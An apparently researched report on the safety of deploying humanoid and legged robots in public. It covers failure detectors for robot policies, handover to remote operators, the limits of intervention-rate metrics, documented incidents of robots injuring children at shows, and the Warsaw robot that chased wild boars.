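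Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. Researchers therefore build separate failure detectors that run while the robot works.

Liu and colleagues compared nine detectors. In one test, a simulated robot arm controlled by the model π0 handled household objects, failing in 60 runs and succeeding in 90. The table shows results for five of the detectors, averaged over several sensitivity settings. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published detection and accuracy figures.

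| What the detector uses | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average alarm time, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in generating movements (Diff-DAgger) | 99% | 93% | 12% before the failure began |
| Disagreement between plans (STAC) | 94% | 78% | 8% before |
| The model's internal signals (SAFE-LSTM) | 90% | 16% | 6% after |
| Unfamiliar images and uncertain movements (FIPER) | 85% | 12% | 18% after |
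| Camera images and the predicted result of the next movement (ReAP) | 78% | 5% | 5% before |

The detectors that warned earliest also raised an alarm in most successful runs, so their high detection rates mean little. ReAP had the best balance between catching failures and avoiding false alarms in this comparison, but it missed more than a fifth of the failures. Its timing figures are approximate because another AI model estimated when each failure began.

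The same method performed worse with a different robot model, OpenVLA. It caught 81 per cent of failures but raised false alarms in 27 per cent of successful runs. When Liu and colleagues tested it on tasks that were not in its training data, its balanced accuracy was only 68 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On real robot arms, with 40 runs per task, balanced accuracy was 71 per cent for folding cloth, 80 per cent for picking up cubes and 90 per cent for stacking plates.

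Other detectors also do worse outside simulation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports perfect separation of failed and successful attempts in one simulated set of tasks. On a real robot, the detector scored the failed attempt higher than the successful one in 84 per cent of comparisons (uncertainty interval 64 to 100 per cent). The false-alarm rate was 13 per cent, or one false alarm, because the robot data included only eight successful attempts.

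Poor training labels explain some of the badly timed alarms. Ma and colleagues point out that many detectors learn from runs marked as failures from start to finish, although the robot usually begins normally, so the detectors learn to treat some normal behaviour as failure. They inspected runs frame by frame and marked the point where each one first went wrong. To reduce the number of runs people had to label, they had the software select those for which its predictions were least certain.

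A failure detector can either watch the scene or read the robot model's internal signals. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) explains that internal signals can reveal a failure before it is visible, but that developers must refit the detector for every robot model. An operating company should therefore ask for new test results whenever the supplier changes the model.

The more serious limitation is that these tests involve robot arms and objects, not walking robots and pedestrians. The detectors are also designed to detect failure at the assigned task, so they might raise no alarm if a robot stepped on someone's foot and then delivered its parcel.

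Fall detectors do address walking, but the longest average warning Meng and colleagues achieved was 1.22 seconds, which is too short for a remote stop. The version that gave this warning time also misclassified 4.1 per cent of stable states as falls. They had to retrain the predictor for a controller with a different gait, so an update to the walking software can invalidate the predictor's test results.

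### False alarms over a whole shift

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms, because hazards are rare. A ten-hour shift has 3,600 ten-second windows. Suppose four of them contain a hazard, and the detector catches 95 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other windows:

- real alarms: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8
- false alarms: 3,596 × 0.01 ≈ 36

Ten robots that each raise about 40 alarms in a shift produce about 400 in total, or one every 90 seconds. Fewer than one in ten of these alarms is real.

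Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The strict and sensitive settings in this table are assumptions for comparison.

| Setting | Hazards caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms per robot | Share that is real | Time between alarms, ten robots | Hazards missed, ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 7 | 47% | 9 min | 8 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 40 | 10% | 90 s | 2 |
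| Sensitive | 99% | 5% | 184 | 2% | 20 s | 0.4 |

If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, the middle setting takes up a third of the ten-hour shift. The sensitive setting would require 15 hours of checking per shift. The strict setting leaves plenty of time but misses eight of the 40 hazards.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with ReAP, which has one part that assesses the current image and another that predicts the result of the next movement. In a single test with OpenVLA, counting an alarm from either part caught 62 of 75 failures but produced 21 false alarms in 75 successful runs. Requiring both parts to raise an alarm reduced the false alarms to six but caught only 41 failures.

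Each trigger adds its own false alarms. If each of the eight triggers in the table of starting values gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of windows, up to 8 per cent of windows could contain one, or nearly 290 windows in a shift. The company therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate of the whole system.

Suppliers also count false alarms in different ways. Liu and colleagues count them per run, while the calculation above counts them per ten-second window. If errors were independent, a rate of 1 per cent per window would mean a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in an hour. As with fall detectors, the useful figure is false alarms per hour, in this case measured on a comparable street.

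Using different thresholds for different responses is better than a single compromise. The robot can slow down at the sensitive setting, because 180 false alarms of ten seconds each add up to only half an hour of slow walking. It should call an operator only at a stricter setting, or when the uncertainty persists after it has stopped. Waiting for a second alarm also filters out brief errors, but the robot must stand still while it waits, and waiting helps less when the cause lasts, such as low sun shining into the camera.

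### Handing over control

Handover is the transfer of control between robot and human, including the time the human needs to understand the scene. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a sequence for remotely supervised cars that also suits walking robots. The vehicle begins a manoeuvre to reach a safe state and alerts the operator. The operator connects, assesses the situation and takes over once the vehicle is safe, usually at a standstill. After returning control, the operator continues to monitor the vehicle before disconnecting.

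Stopping the robot first gives operators the time they need to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. That measure can understate how long a handover takes, because a driver can grab the controls before understanding the reason for the request.

Research on drivers suggests how people respond when they have to step in after doing something else. *When Context Dominates* (2026) summarises earlier findings that these drivers are less aware of the situation and respond more slowly. The experiment in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave 37 people in a driving simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice while they worked on another task. A robot walking at one metre per second would cover 4 to 12 metres in those times. A remote operator may need longer than a driver,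 who is already in the vehicle and can look around.

Over-trust makes late takeovers more likely. An operator who has watched a robot avoid hundreds of pedestrians may assume it will avoid the next one, and act only when the robot is already too close. Frequent false alarms reduce trust, which can be just as dangerous because the operator starts dismissing alarms without reading them. The driving studies don't show how strong either effect is among people who supervise walking robots, so a company has to test its own staff.

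A test for overreliance on the detector can reuse the staged video incidents used to measure reaction times, showing some with an alarm and some without. If operators notice most hazards with an alarm but few without one, they are relying too heavily on the detector. The test should also include false alarms, to see whether operators approve a restart without looking.

The display also affects trust. *Attune* (2026), a paper on people who monitor robots remotely, cites evidence that how a robot presents its autonomy affects how well the operator understands the situation. A green label reading "autonomous" may suggest that all is well. A display of what the robot has detected and what it plans to do would be more useful, because the operator could see when the robot has failed to detect a child.

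A handover procedure for a walking robot could work like this:

1. The robot stops and warns people nearby.
2. The display shows why it stopped, its posture, a live picture and the ten seconds before the alarm.
3. The operator identifies the nearest person and checks every direction in which the robot could move or fall.
4. The operator takes control, and the robot confirms the change with a sound or light.
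5. Before returning control, the operator checks that the original problem has gone, then watches for at least 30 seconds.

If the operator can't see enough to complete the third step, an attendant has to take over on site. The company should use drills to time the procedure from the alarm to the first correct action. It should also tell operators that they may stop the robot whenever they are unsure, and never penalise them for an unnecessary stop.

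### Why intervention rates mislead

Companies often present a low number of interventions per hour or kilometre as proof that a robot is safe, but they differ in what they count as an intervention. Suppose that in ten hours a robot stops itself 40 times, asks for advice six times and needs two takeovers, and an attendant once moves a bin out of its way. A company that counts only takeovers would report 0.2 interventions an hour, while one that counts every event would report 4.9.

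Counts of human interventions leave out some of the help robots receive. The fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found that staff quietly followed delivery robots that appeared to travel unassisted. Even remote-driving figures depend on how an intervention is defined. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) counts a disengagement when the safety driver in the car presses a pedal or moves the steering wheel. A similar definition would leave out an attendant who prevents an accident by asking a child to step back.

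Comparisons of intervention rates also depend on whether interventions are counted per hour or per kilometre. Two robots may each need four interventions in ten hours. If one covers nine kilometres in a busy shopping street and the other covers 32 kilometres on an empty path, the first has more than three times as many interventions per kilometre, although its route was harder. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in reports on self-driving cars, where companies choose different routes, vehicles and testing strategies.

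California's experience is a warning against relying on such counts. The state used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, including routine and precautionary ones. California DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the new rules focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and also require data on distance travelled. The rules were adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

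Those measures need adjusting for legged robots. The California DMV proposal counted braking that reduced a car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, but a robot walking at one metre per second cannot slow by that much. A more useful measure would be how often the robot stops with someone already inside its clearance distance.

A low rate can also mean that operators have stopped paying attention. If the company rewards staff for few interventions, they may wait too long before acting. The following records make the rate easier to interpret:

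| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Each response, its trigger and who started it | Separates a short pause from a takeover |
| Time of the trigger, the first human action and the first correct action | Reveals late takeovers |
| A reviewer's judgement of whether the intervention was necessary | Separates precaution from rescue |
| Physical help from attendants, shop staff or passers-by | Includes work that the software doesn't log |
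| Hours, kilometres and number of people who came within the stop distance | Measures how often something could have gone wrong |
| Route, weather, light and software version | Allows comparison under similar conditions |
| Hazards that nobody responded to, from a random sample of video | Reveals what both the robot and the operator missed |

The reviewer can't always tell what would have happened without the intervention. For example, *Standing Tall* (2025) reports that a fall detector's false-alarm rate on a real two-legged robot is unknown because every alarm started a recovery movement. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by recording alarms without letting them affect the robot. A company can test a new detector the same way, as long as the existing safeguards stay on.

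Even careful records from a small deployment provide little information about how often rare injuries happen. If a robot walks for 100 hours without hurting anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one injury every 33 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. Near misses are more frequent, so they are more useful for comparing one month with another on the same route. If interventions fall while the video sample shows more missed hazards, the company should check its operators' workload before giving them more robots.

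## Working near pedestrians, children and crowds

Most reported injuries to bystanders happened at shows, where a humanoid danced or performed martial arts within reach of people, many of them children. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), noted the same pattern. The cases can't give an injury rate because nobody counts the shows where nothing goes wrong, but they are useful for working out who was in control and which precaution was missing.

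### Kicks, blows and falls

On 12 November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, while her kindergarten group was standing around it. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. Her mother watched the security footage several times. According to her account in 第一财经's *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026), her daughter had not moved when the robot, under a staff member's control, approached the children, took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised.

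After a robot kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth, the museum blamed the operator for misjudging the safe distance and operating the robot wrongly, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The operator was a technology company's full-time employee and was still in training. A person steering a robot in the same hall can normally see the children around it, so a better camera or a faster link would probably not have prevented the kick. A barrier would have, but the museum had not put one up or marked a warning line. A rule that trainees practise in an empty hall would also have kept the girl safe.

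On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at a botanical garden's amusement park in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, kicked a boy of about six in the abdomen. Reports conflict over how the robot was controlled. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, summarising Chinese reports in *中國兒童節驚魂！* (2026), wrote that the park's manager was controlling it. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports that the boy's parents complained that staff were driving it. But Kowal (2026) describes a programmed kung-fu routine in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the cause as not established and identifies the robot only as a likely Unitree G1.

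Both versions may be true, because an operator can choose when to trigger a stored kick that the software then carries out. The robot kicked the boy, who escaped serious injury, and no cordon kept spectators back. A Hong Kong news report, *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), adds that the robot kept advancing along a carpet as it punched and kicked. A barrier set well back from the carpet would have protected the boy however the robot was controlled.

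In March 2026, a dancing humanoid robot in China's Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its arm as it turned towards the crowd. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a machine-written summary, places the show in a shopping mall, but the Liberty Times article *又出包！* (2026) describes a street performance. The boy cried and held his mouth, according to *宇樹機器人在陝西表演暴走* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, but the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo wrote that the video showed him smiling and apparently not in much pain.

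Staff grabbed the robot, but it kept dancing for more than ten seconds before they shut it off. A social media post embedded in the Liberty Times article claims the handler pulled the robot away and pressed pause on a remote control. If so, someone nearby could stop the robot but did so only after the blow. The dance was probably a stored routine, since the robot carried on while staff held it. World Journal reported there was no guard rail.

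A tape or rope is not enough to keep children out. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a stage behind a cordon at a shopping mall in Linyi, Shandong province. Staff repeatedly told people to stay back, but children climbed over the cordon to touch the robots, and one robot's leg hit a boy during a martial arts sequence. The rental company said its robots cannot interrupt a movement in time once they have received the command, 第一财经 reported. A solid barrier would have kept the boy out, and if staff had been able to interrupt the routine, they would have had a chance to stop the robot when he crossed the cordon.

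A barrier also protects people when the robot leaves its planned area. According to 中国新闻周刊, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path in Chengdu in February 2026 and knocked down an older spectator in the front row, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. The performance area had no physical barrier. It is unclear whether anyone was steering the robot at the time.

The least certain case comes from Scenari Economici's *Robotica, intelligenza artificiale e danni collaterali*, which describes a G1 that lost its balance during a show and broke a man's nose. It gives no place, date or operator, so neither the fracture nor its cause can be treated as established. If the robot did strike him as it fell, a stop command would hardly have helped, and only standing farther away would have protected him.

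Four-legged robots can also hurt small children. In Wuhan in June 2026, a robot dog hit a two-year-old girl on the forehead outside a robot shop as she crouched to play with it. Her family said another child was operating it and staff gave no warning, according to the People's Daily article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026). A shop assistant said staff normally stand beside children who use the controls, but did not know what had happened this time. The shop plans to fence off a separate area. It should also keep the controls away from children whenever anyone is inside the fence.

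The same article describes an accident at a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016. Staff pressed "forward" instead of "back", and the robot broke a glass panel, which cut a visitor's ankle. The maker said that the robot's obstacle sensors were off because its face mask was open, and that staff did not press stop in time. Even with the wrong button pressed, the accident would not have happened if the robot could not move while its obstacle sensors were off.

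Unexpected contact doesn't always cause injury. At a university sports event in Xi'an, a dancing humanoid hugged a student without warning. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), another machine-written summary, attributes the hug to signal interference from drones. This is unconfirmed, but a show with both robots and drones needs a radio interference test with every machine switched on.

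### Fright without contact

On 5 March 2026, an older woman in Macau stopped in a narrow pedestrian lane to check her phone, and a humanoid robot stopped behind her. When she turned round, its lights alarmed her. She felt unwell and went to hospital, although the robot had not touched her, according to Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*. A man in his fifties was operating the robot, which belonged to an education centre. The head of the centre said the robot combined programmed movement with remote oversight and could avoid obstacles.

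The robot did well by the usual measure of collision avoidance, because it detected a person and stopped without touching her. But software that treats people as obstacles doesn't account for whether they know the robot is there. The operator may also have had trouble telling whether the woman knew, since a camera behind her would have shown her back and little sign of where her attention was. An attendant walking ahead could have spoken to her first. The robot could also have waited several metres back with its lights dimmed, or stayed out of a lane too narrow for her to move aside.

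Video showed the robot waving its arms after it had startled the woman, while she shouted at it and onlookers gathered, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. Whatever the movement was for, she could easily have taken it as a threat. An operator who sees that someone is upset should lower the robot's arms and keep it still.

A robot can frighten people without moving. In November 2026 a hospital in Nanjing removed a humanoid guide after visitors complained. It had long black hair, a white medical gown and a bowed head, and one visitor wrote that they nearly fainted, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews. Nobody needed to intervene in the robot's movement, but staff could have found the problem beforehand by showing a few patients the robot both at work and in its idle or switched-off posture.

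### Blocked pavements

Delivery robots better show what happens when machines use a pavement every day. More than 4,000 people have signed a petition in Chicago to suspend them until the city has checked their safety and set rules, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported. John Roberts, who started the petition, says people often have to step into the road to get past the robots, and that the warning flag on one robot hit somebody. In Glendale, California, Mayor Ardashes Kassakhian saw a robot and an older person stuck facing each other on a narrow pavement, and broken-down robots blocking the way. These are complaints and individual observations, so they don't show how often these problems happen.

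Most pedestrians dislike stepping into the road to get around a robot, but a wheelchair user may be unable to do so. If a robot stops on a dropped kerb, it may also prevent a wheelchair user from leaving the crossing. A remote operator might think the robot is waiting safely because the wheelchair user is out of view.

Legged robots can obstruct pavements at least as seriously as other robots. A 1.3-metre humanoid lying across a pavement 1.5 metres wide leaves a gap of 20 centimetres. A standing humanoid also needs room in case it falls. If it waits with its feet 25 centimetres from a wall, it could fall across the next 1.3 metres of pavement. A wheelchair needs about 0.9 metres to pass, so the pavement would have to be about 2.5 metres wide for the wheelchair user to stay out of reach. On a narrower pavement, the robot should move into an entrance or a side street before the wheelchair user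 reaches it.

A blind pedestrian's long cane can pass between a humanoid's feet or under a quadruped's body, so the person may walk into the robot before the cane touches it. Warning lights don't help, and a robot that stands still may be almost silent. The robot should make a quiet, recognisable sound as it moves and announce where it is when someone with a cane approaches. The company should test these sounds with blind pedestrians, because a loud or constant sound could mask the traffic they are listening for.

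People's Daily reported that in March 2024 a wheeled serving robot knocked down a child under four who was running through a restaurant in Chaozhou, Guangdong province, and that the child was cut near the left eyebrow. A humanoid would need more space in the same restaurant, because a child who ran into its legs could knock it over.

### How people react, and how to measure it

People may feel uneasy even when they are well outside a robot's clearance distance. The distance at which they feel comfortable probably depends on the robot's height, speed and sound, and on whether they saw it coming, so a company can't calculate it from the robot's dimensions alone.

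Experiments with other kinds of robot are only a rough guide. In *Dancing with a Robot*, Ngo, Patel and colleagues evaluated the experiences of 18 children with a costumed robot arm that performed autonomously in an art installation shown around the United Kingdom. Studying real visitors in a public setting is an advantage over a laboratory, but these children had come to see a performance, and the arm couldn't walk up behind them as a mobile robot could. The sample is also small for judging safety. If a robot frightened none of 18 children, it could still frighten up to 15 per cent of all children, at 95 per cent confidence. With 60 children, the limit falls to 5 per cent.

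The incidents suggest that children often don't step back. The girl in Xiangyang stood still, the toddler in Wuhan crouched, and the children in Linyi climbed over a cordon. A former robot rental worker told 第一财经 that adults are used to the shows now and that most of those who gather round are children. A warning message that relies on everyone moving away is therefore a weak safeguard.

An operating company can measure comfort distance before it uses a route. It could ask 60 volunteers, including older people, wheelchair users and blind people, to stand on a closed path while the robot approaches. Each volunteer says "stop" when the robot feels too close, and the robot always stops outside its clearance distance. The trial should compare approaches from the front, the side and behind, at 0.25 and 0.5 metres per second, with and without a sound. The order should vary, because people may get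 used to the robot over several approaches. Children should take part only with a parent present and a barrier between the child and the robot.

The average distance that volunteers prefer would be a poor choice for the street, since about half of them may want more space. If nine out of ten are comfortable at 2.6 metres, that is a better starting point. Even 2.6 metres will be too close when a robot approaches from behind, because the volunteers know that a robot is coming and a pedestrian may not.

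Staff can correct for that by watching the route and counting how many passers-by stop suddenly, change sides, step into the road or move a child away. They should make the same count on a day when an attendant walks the route without a robot, since people also step aside for one another. Someone who stops to film the robot may be curious or worried, so staff should ask a sample of people afterwards.

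Some people will shout at a robot, push it or try to knock it over. Pushing a humanoid is especially dangerous because it could hurt the person who pushed it or a child nearby as it steps to regain its balance or falls. The operator shouldn't use the robot to push back or block anyone's way. If one calm request to stop doesn't work, the attendant should move other people away and end the outing.

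### Preparing the route

A route surveyor should first measure the narrowest points between walls, parked bicycles and café tables, and mark every place where the robot can wait without blocking a door or a dropped kerb. The survey should be done at the hour when the robot will walk, because a pavement that is quiet at ten in the morning may be full when a nearby school lets out. The route should avoid lanes like the one in Macau, even if the robot fits.

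At the recommended limit of 0.5 metres per second, a robot will rarely catch up with anyone walking normally. Most people it approaches from behind will have stopped or be walking very slowly. Many may be old, unwell or looking at a phone, so approaching them is more delicate than approaching a typical pedestrian.

The distances below are starting values for the 1.3-metre humanoid moving at up to 0.5 metres per second. They are based on the robot's stopping distances for an onboard stop, and the company should increase them if its own comfort trial gives larger distances.

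| Situation | Robot | Attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has stopped with their back to the robot | Waits at least 3 m behind, arms lowered and lights dimmed | Walks into the person's view before speaking |
| Someone walks towards the robot | Moves to one side early, then stops at 2.5 m | Keeps the other side free |
| A wheelchair, a pram or a person with a white cane approaches | Leaves the path, or turns back if there is no room | Tells the person where the robot is |
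| A child comes within 10 m | Slows, then stops at 3.6 m if the child runs towards it | Moves between the child and the robot |
| People begin to gather | Stops and performs no gestures | Keeps a way out open |

When the robot has to approach someone who asked for help, it should come from the front and slightly to one side, so that the person can see it early and has room to walk past. It should stop outside the clearance distance and let the person decide whether to come closer.

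### Barriers for fast routines

Any kick, spin, jump or wide arm swing needs a hard barrier, even if the routine has run safely many times. Zhou Di, an engineer whom 第一财经 interviewed, recommends these barriers as well as limits on joint force and range of motion. He warns that crowds can block a robot's sensors and that many shows don't reduce its force, for the sake of a better performance.

The barrier's distance from the edge of the planned performance area should be at least

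barrier distance = reach of the falling robot + drift before it stops + reach of a spectator's arm

If the 1.3-metre robot drifted at 0.2 metres per second for ten seconds after something went wrong, roughly as long as the robot in Shaanxi, it would travel 2 metres. If a spectator can reach 0.6 metres over the barrier, the total is 1.3 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.9 metres. A stop that worked within one second would reduce the drift to 0.2 metres and the total to 2.1 metres. The company should measure the drift in rehearsal, including the worst run.

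Children shouldn't be able to climb over the barrier or crawl under it, and it shouldn't contain glass that the robot could break. An electronic fence is a useful addition because it keeps the robot inside a set area, but it doesn't keep children out. According to 第一财经, a pilot scheme for robot shows in a Beijing development zone requires electronic fences and safety staff at fixed venues.

If there is no room for a barrier, the robot can stand still and talk, or wave slowly with its arms set to low force. The maker needs to test handshakes and hugs separately. At a festival in Tianjin, a Unitree H1 lunged at a spectator who held out a hand, according to OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025). A robot within reach of the public should not copy a person's movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025)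 describes a G1 that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements in a test.

### Attendants and the voice from the speaker

One amusement park already divides the work sensibly. Its manager, speaking under a pseudonym, told 中国新闻周刊 that only four people operate its robots and that a safety officer joins the operator at every show. Staff clear the crowd before any large movement, and the robots make no large or fast movements while interacting with children. The manager said that without a common industry standard, such precautions depend on each company's self-discipline.

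In a crowd, the person with the stop control should watch the robot, and a second attendant should face the public from the side where children are most likely to approach. A child running at three metres per second covers 3.6 metres in 1.2 seconds, so an attendant on the far side of the robot would arrive too late. Both should stay far enough away that the robot would not hit them if it fell, unless they have to protect someone.

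The first attendant must have the stop control in hand. Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD told Yicai in *机器人出事故谁担责？* (2026) that rushing up to a humanoid to press an emergency button increases the risk, because the robot may fall when it stops. He also said that many humanoids don't have such a button.

If the robot hits someone, the first attendant stops it while the second goes to the injured person. Viewers of the video from the Shaanxi show criticised staff for securing the robot and ignoring the crying boy. Staff were right to stop a robot that was still swinging its arms, but someone else should have been free to help the boy.

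The robot should carry the operating company's name, a telephone number and its own ID number on the front and back, in letters legible from three metres away. Glendale's councillors at first didn't know which companies owned the delivery robots, according to iDNES.cz. A person must answer the telephone whenever the robot is out. The robot should also say the telephone number aloud on request, for people who can't read the sign.

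A remote operator who speaks through the robot should first make clear that a human is talking. In most encounters, it is enough to say, "I'm a person controlling this robot. It will stay still while you pass." The operator should tell a blind pedestrian where the robot is, for example, "There is a robot two metres ahead of you, on your left." If someone is frightened, the operator should avoid jokes and character voices, apologise, ask whether the person needs help and send the attendant over.

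Clear rules for ending an outing spare staff an argument on the spot:

- A child gets past the barrier. Staff end the routine, and cancel the show if it happens again.
- People surround the robot for more than two minutes, or the attendants can't keep a way out open.
- Someone is frightened, angry or unwell because of the robot.
- Someone pushes or hits the robot.
- The robot blocks a person who has no other way past.

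Leaving a dense crowd can be dangerous, so the robot should walk away only if the attendants can clear the full distance around it. Otherwise it should sit down and switch off. Two people can carry a 35-kilogram machine away once the crowd has thinned.

### The argument over consent

One argument for putting robots among the public is that there is more to learn there, because no test hall contains every kind of pedestrian. People may also get used to robots by meeting them, and a robot that guides visitors or carries goods can be useful to the people around it. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, the Macau education centre had taken its robot to several tourist sites over six months and reported positive feedback. However, the company was promoting itself, and people who avoided the robot probably gave no feedback.

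The main objection is that passers-by never agreed to take part. The Macau operator told police that he was running a test and planned to use the robot to promote his business. The woman in the lane therefore bore a risk from a trial that offered her no benefit. In Chicago, Roberts and his family had to make way for a robot in the only space set aside for pedestrians, and he wondered what a walk would be like with dozens of them.

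Nobody consents individually to cyclists or delivery vans either, as a defender of public trials can point out, but cities have had a long time to set rules for them, and most people know how they behave. Few parents at a robot show could know that the robot might be unable to stop a kick once it has started, so agreeing to watch doesn't mean they accept that risk for their child.

A company can't get consent from every person on a busy street, so it should consider how easily people can avoid its robot. If the robot stays in a fenced part of a square, people can walk round it with little effort. If it is on the only pavement to a clinic, they can't avoid it, and the company needs a much stronger reason than publicity to put it there. Signs at both ends of the route help only if people can read them before choosing which way to go, and if the alternative route is also wheelchair accessible.

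The argument from learning justifies a public trial only when the company has already tested what it can in private, records what happens and changes the robot or the procedure as a result. Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer, argued at a conference in Wuzhen that before deployment, developers must assess the possible harm and who might suffer it, 第一财经 reported. For a street trial, that assessment should involve people who use the route, particularly those who would find it hardest to get out of the way. If they object to a narrow stretch or a certain hour, the company can usually change the plan before the first outing.

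## Working near pets and wild animals

Animals can't read warning signs or obey a request to step back. Once an animal is frightened, stopping the robot doesn't stop the animal, so the operator has to act before then.

### The Warsaw boar chase

On 12 April 2026, the social media account of a G1 humanoid known as Edward Warchocki posted a clip captioned "I'm herding the wild boars into the forest", as translated in Futurism's *Chasing Boars*. In the clip, the robot jogs after the animals across grass and an empty car park. Polskie Radio's *Robot chases wild boars in Warsaw* (2026) reported that there were three boars. According to Super Express' *Edward Warchocki przegonił dziki w Warszawie*, the chase took place near a hotel in the Wawer district, and the robot shouted "sio, sio, sio!", Polish for "shoo".

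The boars disappeared down the street, according to The Standard's *Humanoid robot Edward Warchocki becomes unexpected wild boar deterrent in Warsaw*, so the clip doesn't show that they reached a forest. Herding them there would have been difficult because the G1 moves at two metres per second, while a boar running at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 11. The robot could make the boars run, but it couldn't overtake them to turn them away from a road.

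Reports conflict over who controlled the robot. The Blaze's *Why is a Chinese robot chasing wild boars in Poland?* (2026), citing the technology site Interesting Engineering, states that nobody controls it remotely. Digi24's *Clipul care a devenit viral* reports that the robot's co-creator, Radosław Grzelaczyk, told the broadcaster TVP World that it can walk by itself, but that in public the team stays nearby and controls it manually for safety.

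Grzelaczyk's account is more credible because he runs the robot and had little to gain by making it seem less autonomous. A team member probably steered the chase, although he was describing the team's usual practice, not this clip. The robot has separate systems for movement and conversation, according to Super Express' *Kim jest Edward Warchocki?*. Someone who hears it chatting freely could easily assume it also decides where to walk.

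If the team was teleoperating the robot with a person close by, it was using what is normally the most cautious arrangement. This didn't protect the boars because the person in control wanted the robot to chase them. Manual control helps animals only if the operator has instructions to leave them alone.

The Asia Business Daily's *Humanoid Robot Drives Wild Boars Out of City Center... "For Promotional Purposes"* described the boar chase as a promotional performance with a robot that people partly control remotely. Grzelaczyk and his partner Bartosz Idzik have called their project non-commercial and a kind of joke, but the robot wears a diamond watch from what Grzelaczyk called its first collaboration with a company. A deputy defence minister criticised the robot's later visit to a naval port as careless, according to WP Wiadomości's *Wpuścili chińskiego robota do portu Wojska Polskiego. MON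 reaguje* (2026).

Many viewers enjoyed the clip, and some saw it as a sign that robots could help with practical problems in cities. Others worried about stress to the animals and accidents caused by frightened boars, Polskie Radio reported. One commenter with many boars on their estate, quoted in Fox Business' *Viral video shows humanoid robot chasing wild boars off street*, warned that the animals ignore people until someone scares them. Conservation Frontlines' *Humanoid Robot Chasing Wild Boar in Warsaw* called the chase a surface-level response and argued that technology can deter and monitor animals but can't replace managing their numbers and access to food.

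### Warsaw's boars and the rules for removing them

European rules against African swine fever forbid Warsaw from catching its boars and releasing them in a forest but allow the city to kill them, according to Euronews' *Dziki opanowują Warszawę, miasto sparaliżowane przepisami* (2026). Neither Poland nor the EU has authorised a contraceptive for boars, according to La Posta Comodorense's *Varsovia enfrenta una creciente problemática por la superpoblación de jabalíes urbanos* (2026).

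Warsaw's foresters first consider driving boars away on foot. Their director, Karol Podgórski, said they kill the animals on the spot if they can't drive them off, according to European Pravda's *В Варшаве извинились за отстрел диких кабанов посреди города* (2026).

The local news site Warszawa w Pigułce, in *Alarmujące dane z Warszawy* (2026), advises residents not to approach a boar, chase it off or block its way, especially if it is a sow with young. The robot's team did what residents are supposed to avoid. An operating company should follow the same advice unless the foresters have authorised it in writing to drive animals away. Before driving any away, it should also have a lawyer check the animal-protection and hunting laws, because an exemption for municipal staff may not cover a private firm.

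The city's figures show how often such encounters could happen:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of boars | 3,031 | no figure |
| Reports of all kinds about boars | about 9,000 | 18,082 by October |
| Reported attacks on people | 121 | 186 from January to August |
| Attacks on dogs | 29 | no figure |
| Traffic accidents involving boars | no figure | 302 from January to August |
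| Boars killed by vehicles | 341 | no figure |
| Boars culled | 464 | 75 by March |

La Posta Comodorense gives the population estimate and most of the 2026 figures. Polsat News' *Edward Warchocki w akcji* (2026) gives the culling figures, Conservation Frontlines gives the number of boars killed by vehicles, and European Pravda reports the attacks on dogs. The 2025 total of about 9,000 reports comes from the Greek news site Enikos.

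The attack figures may be unreliable. Warszawa w Pigułce explains that they come from people involved and witnesses, and that the foresters don't investigate each case. Reports rose from 59 in 2024 to 121 in 2025, but publicity may have made people more likely to report an encounter.

### How a frightened animal causes harm

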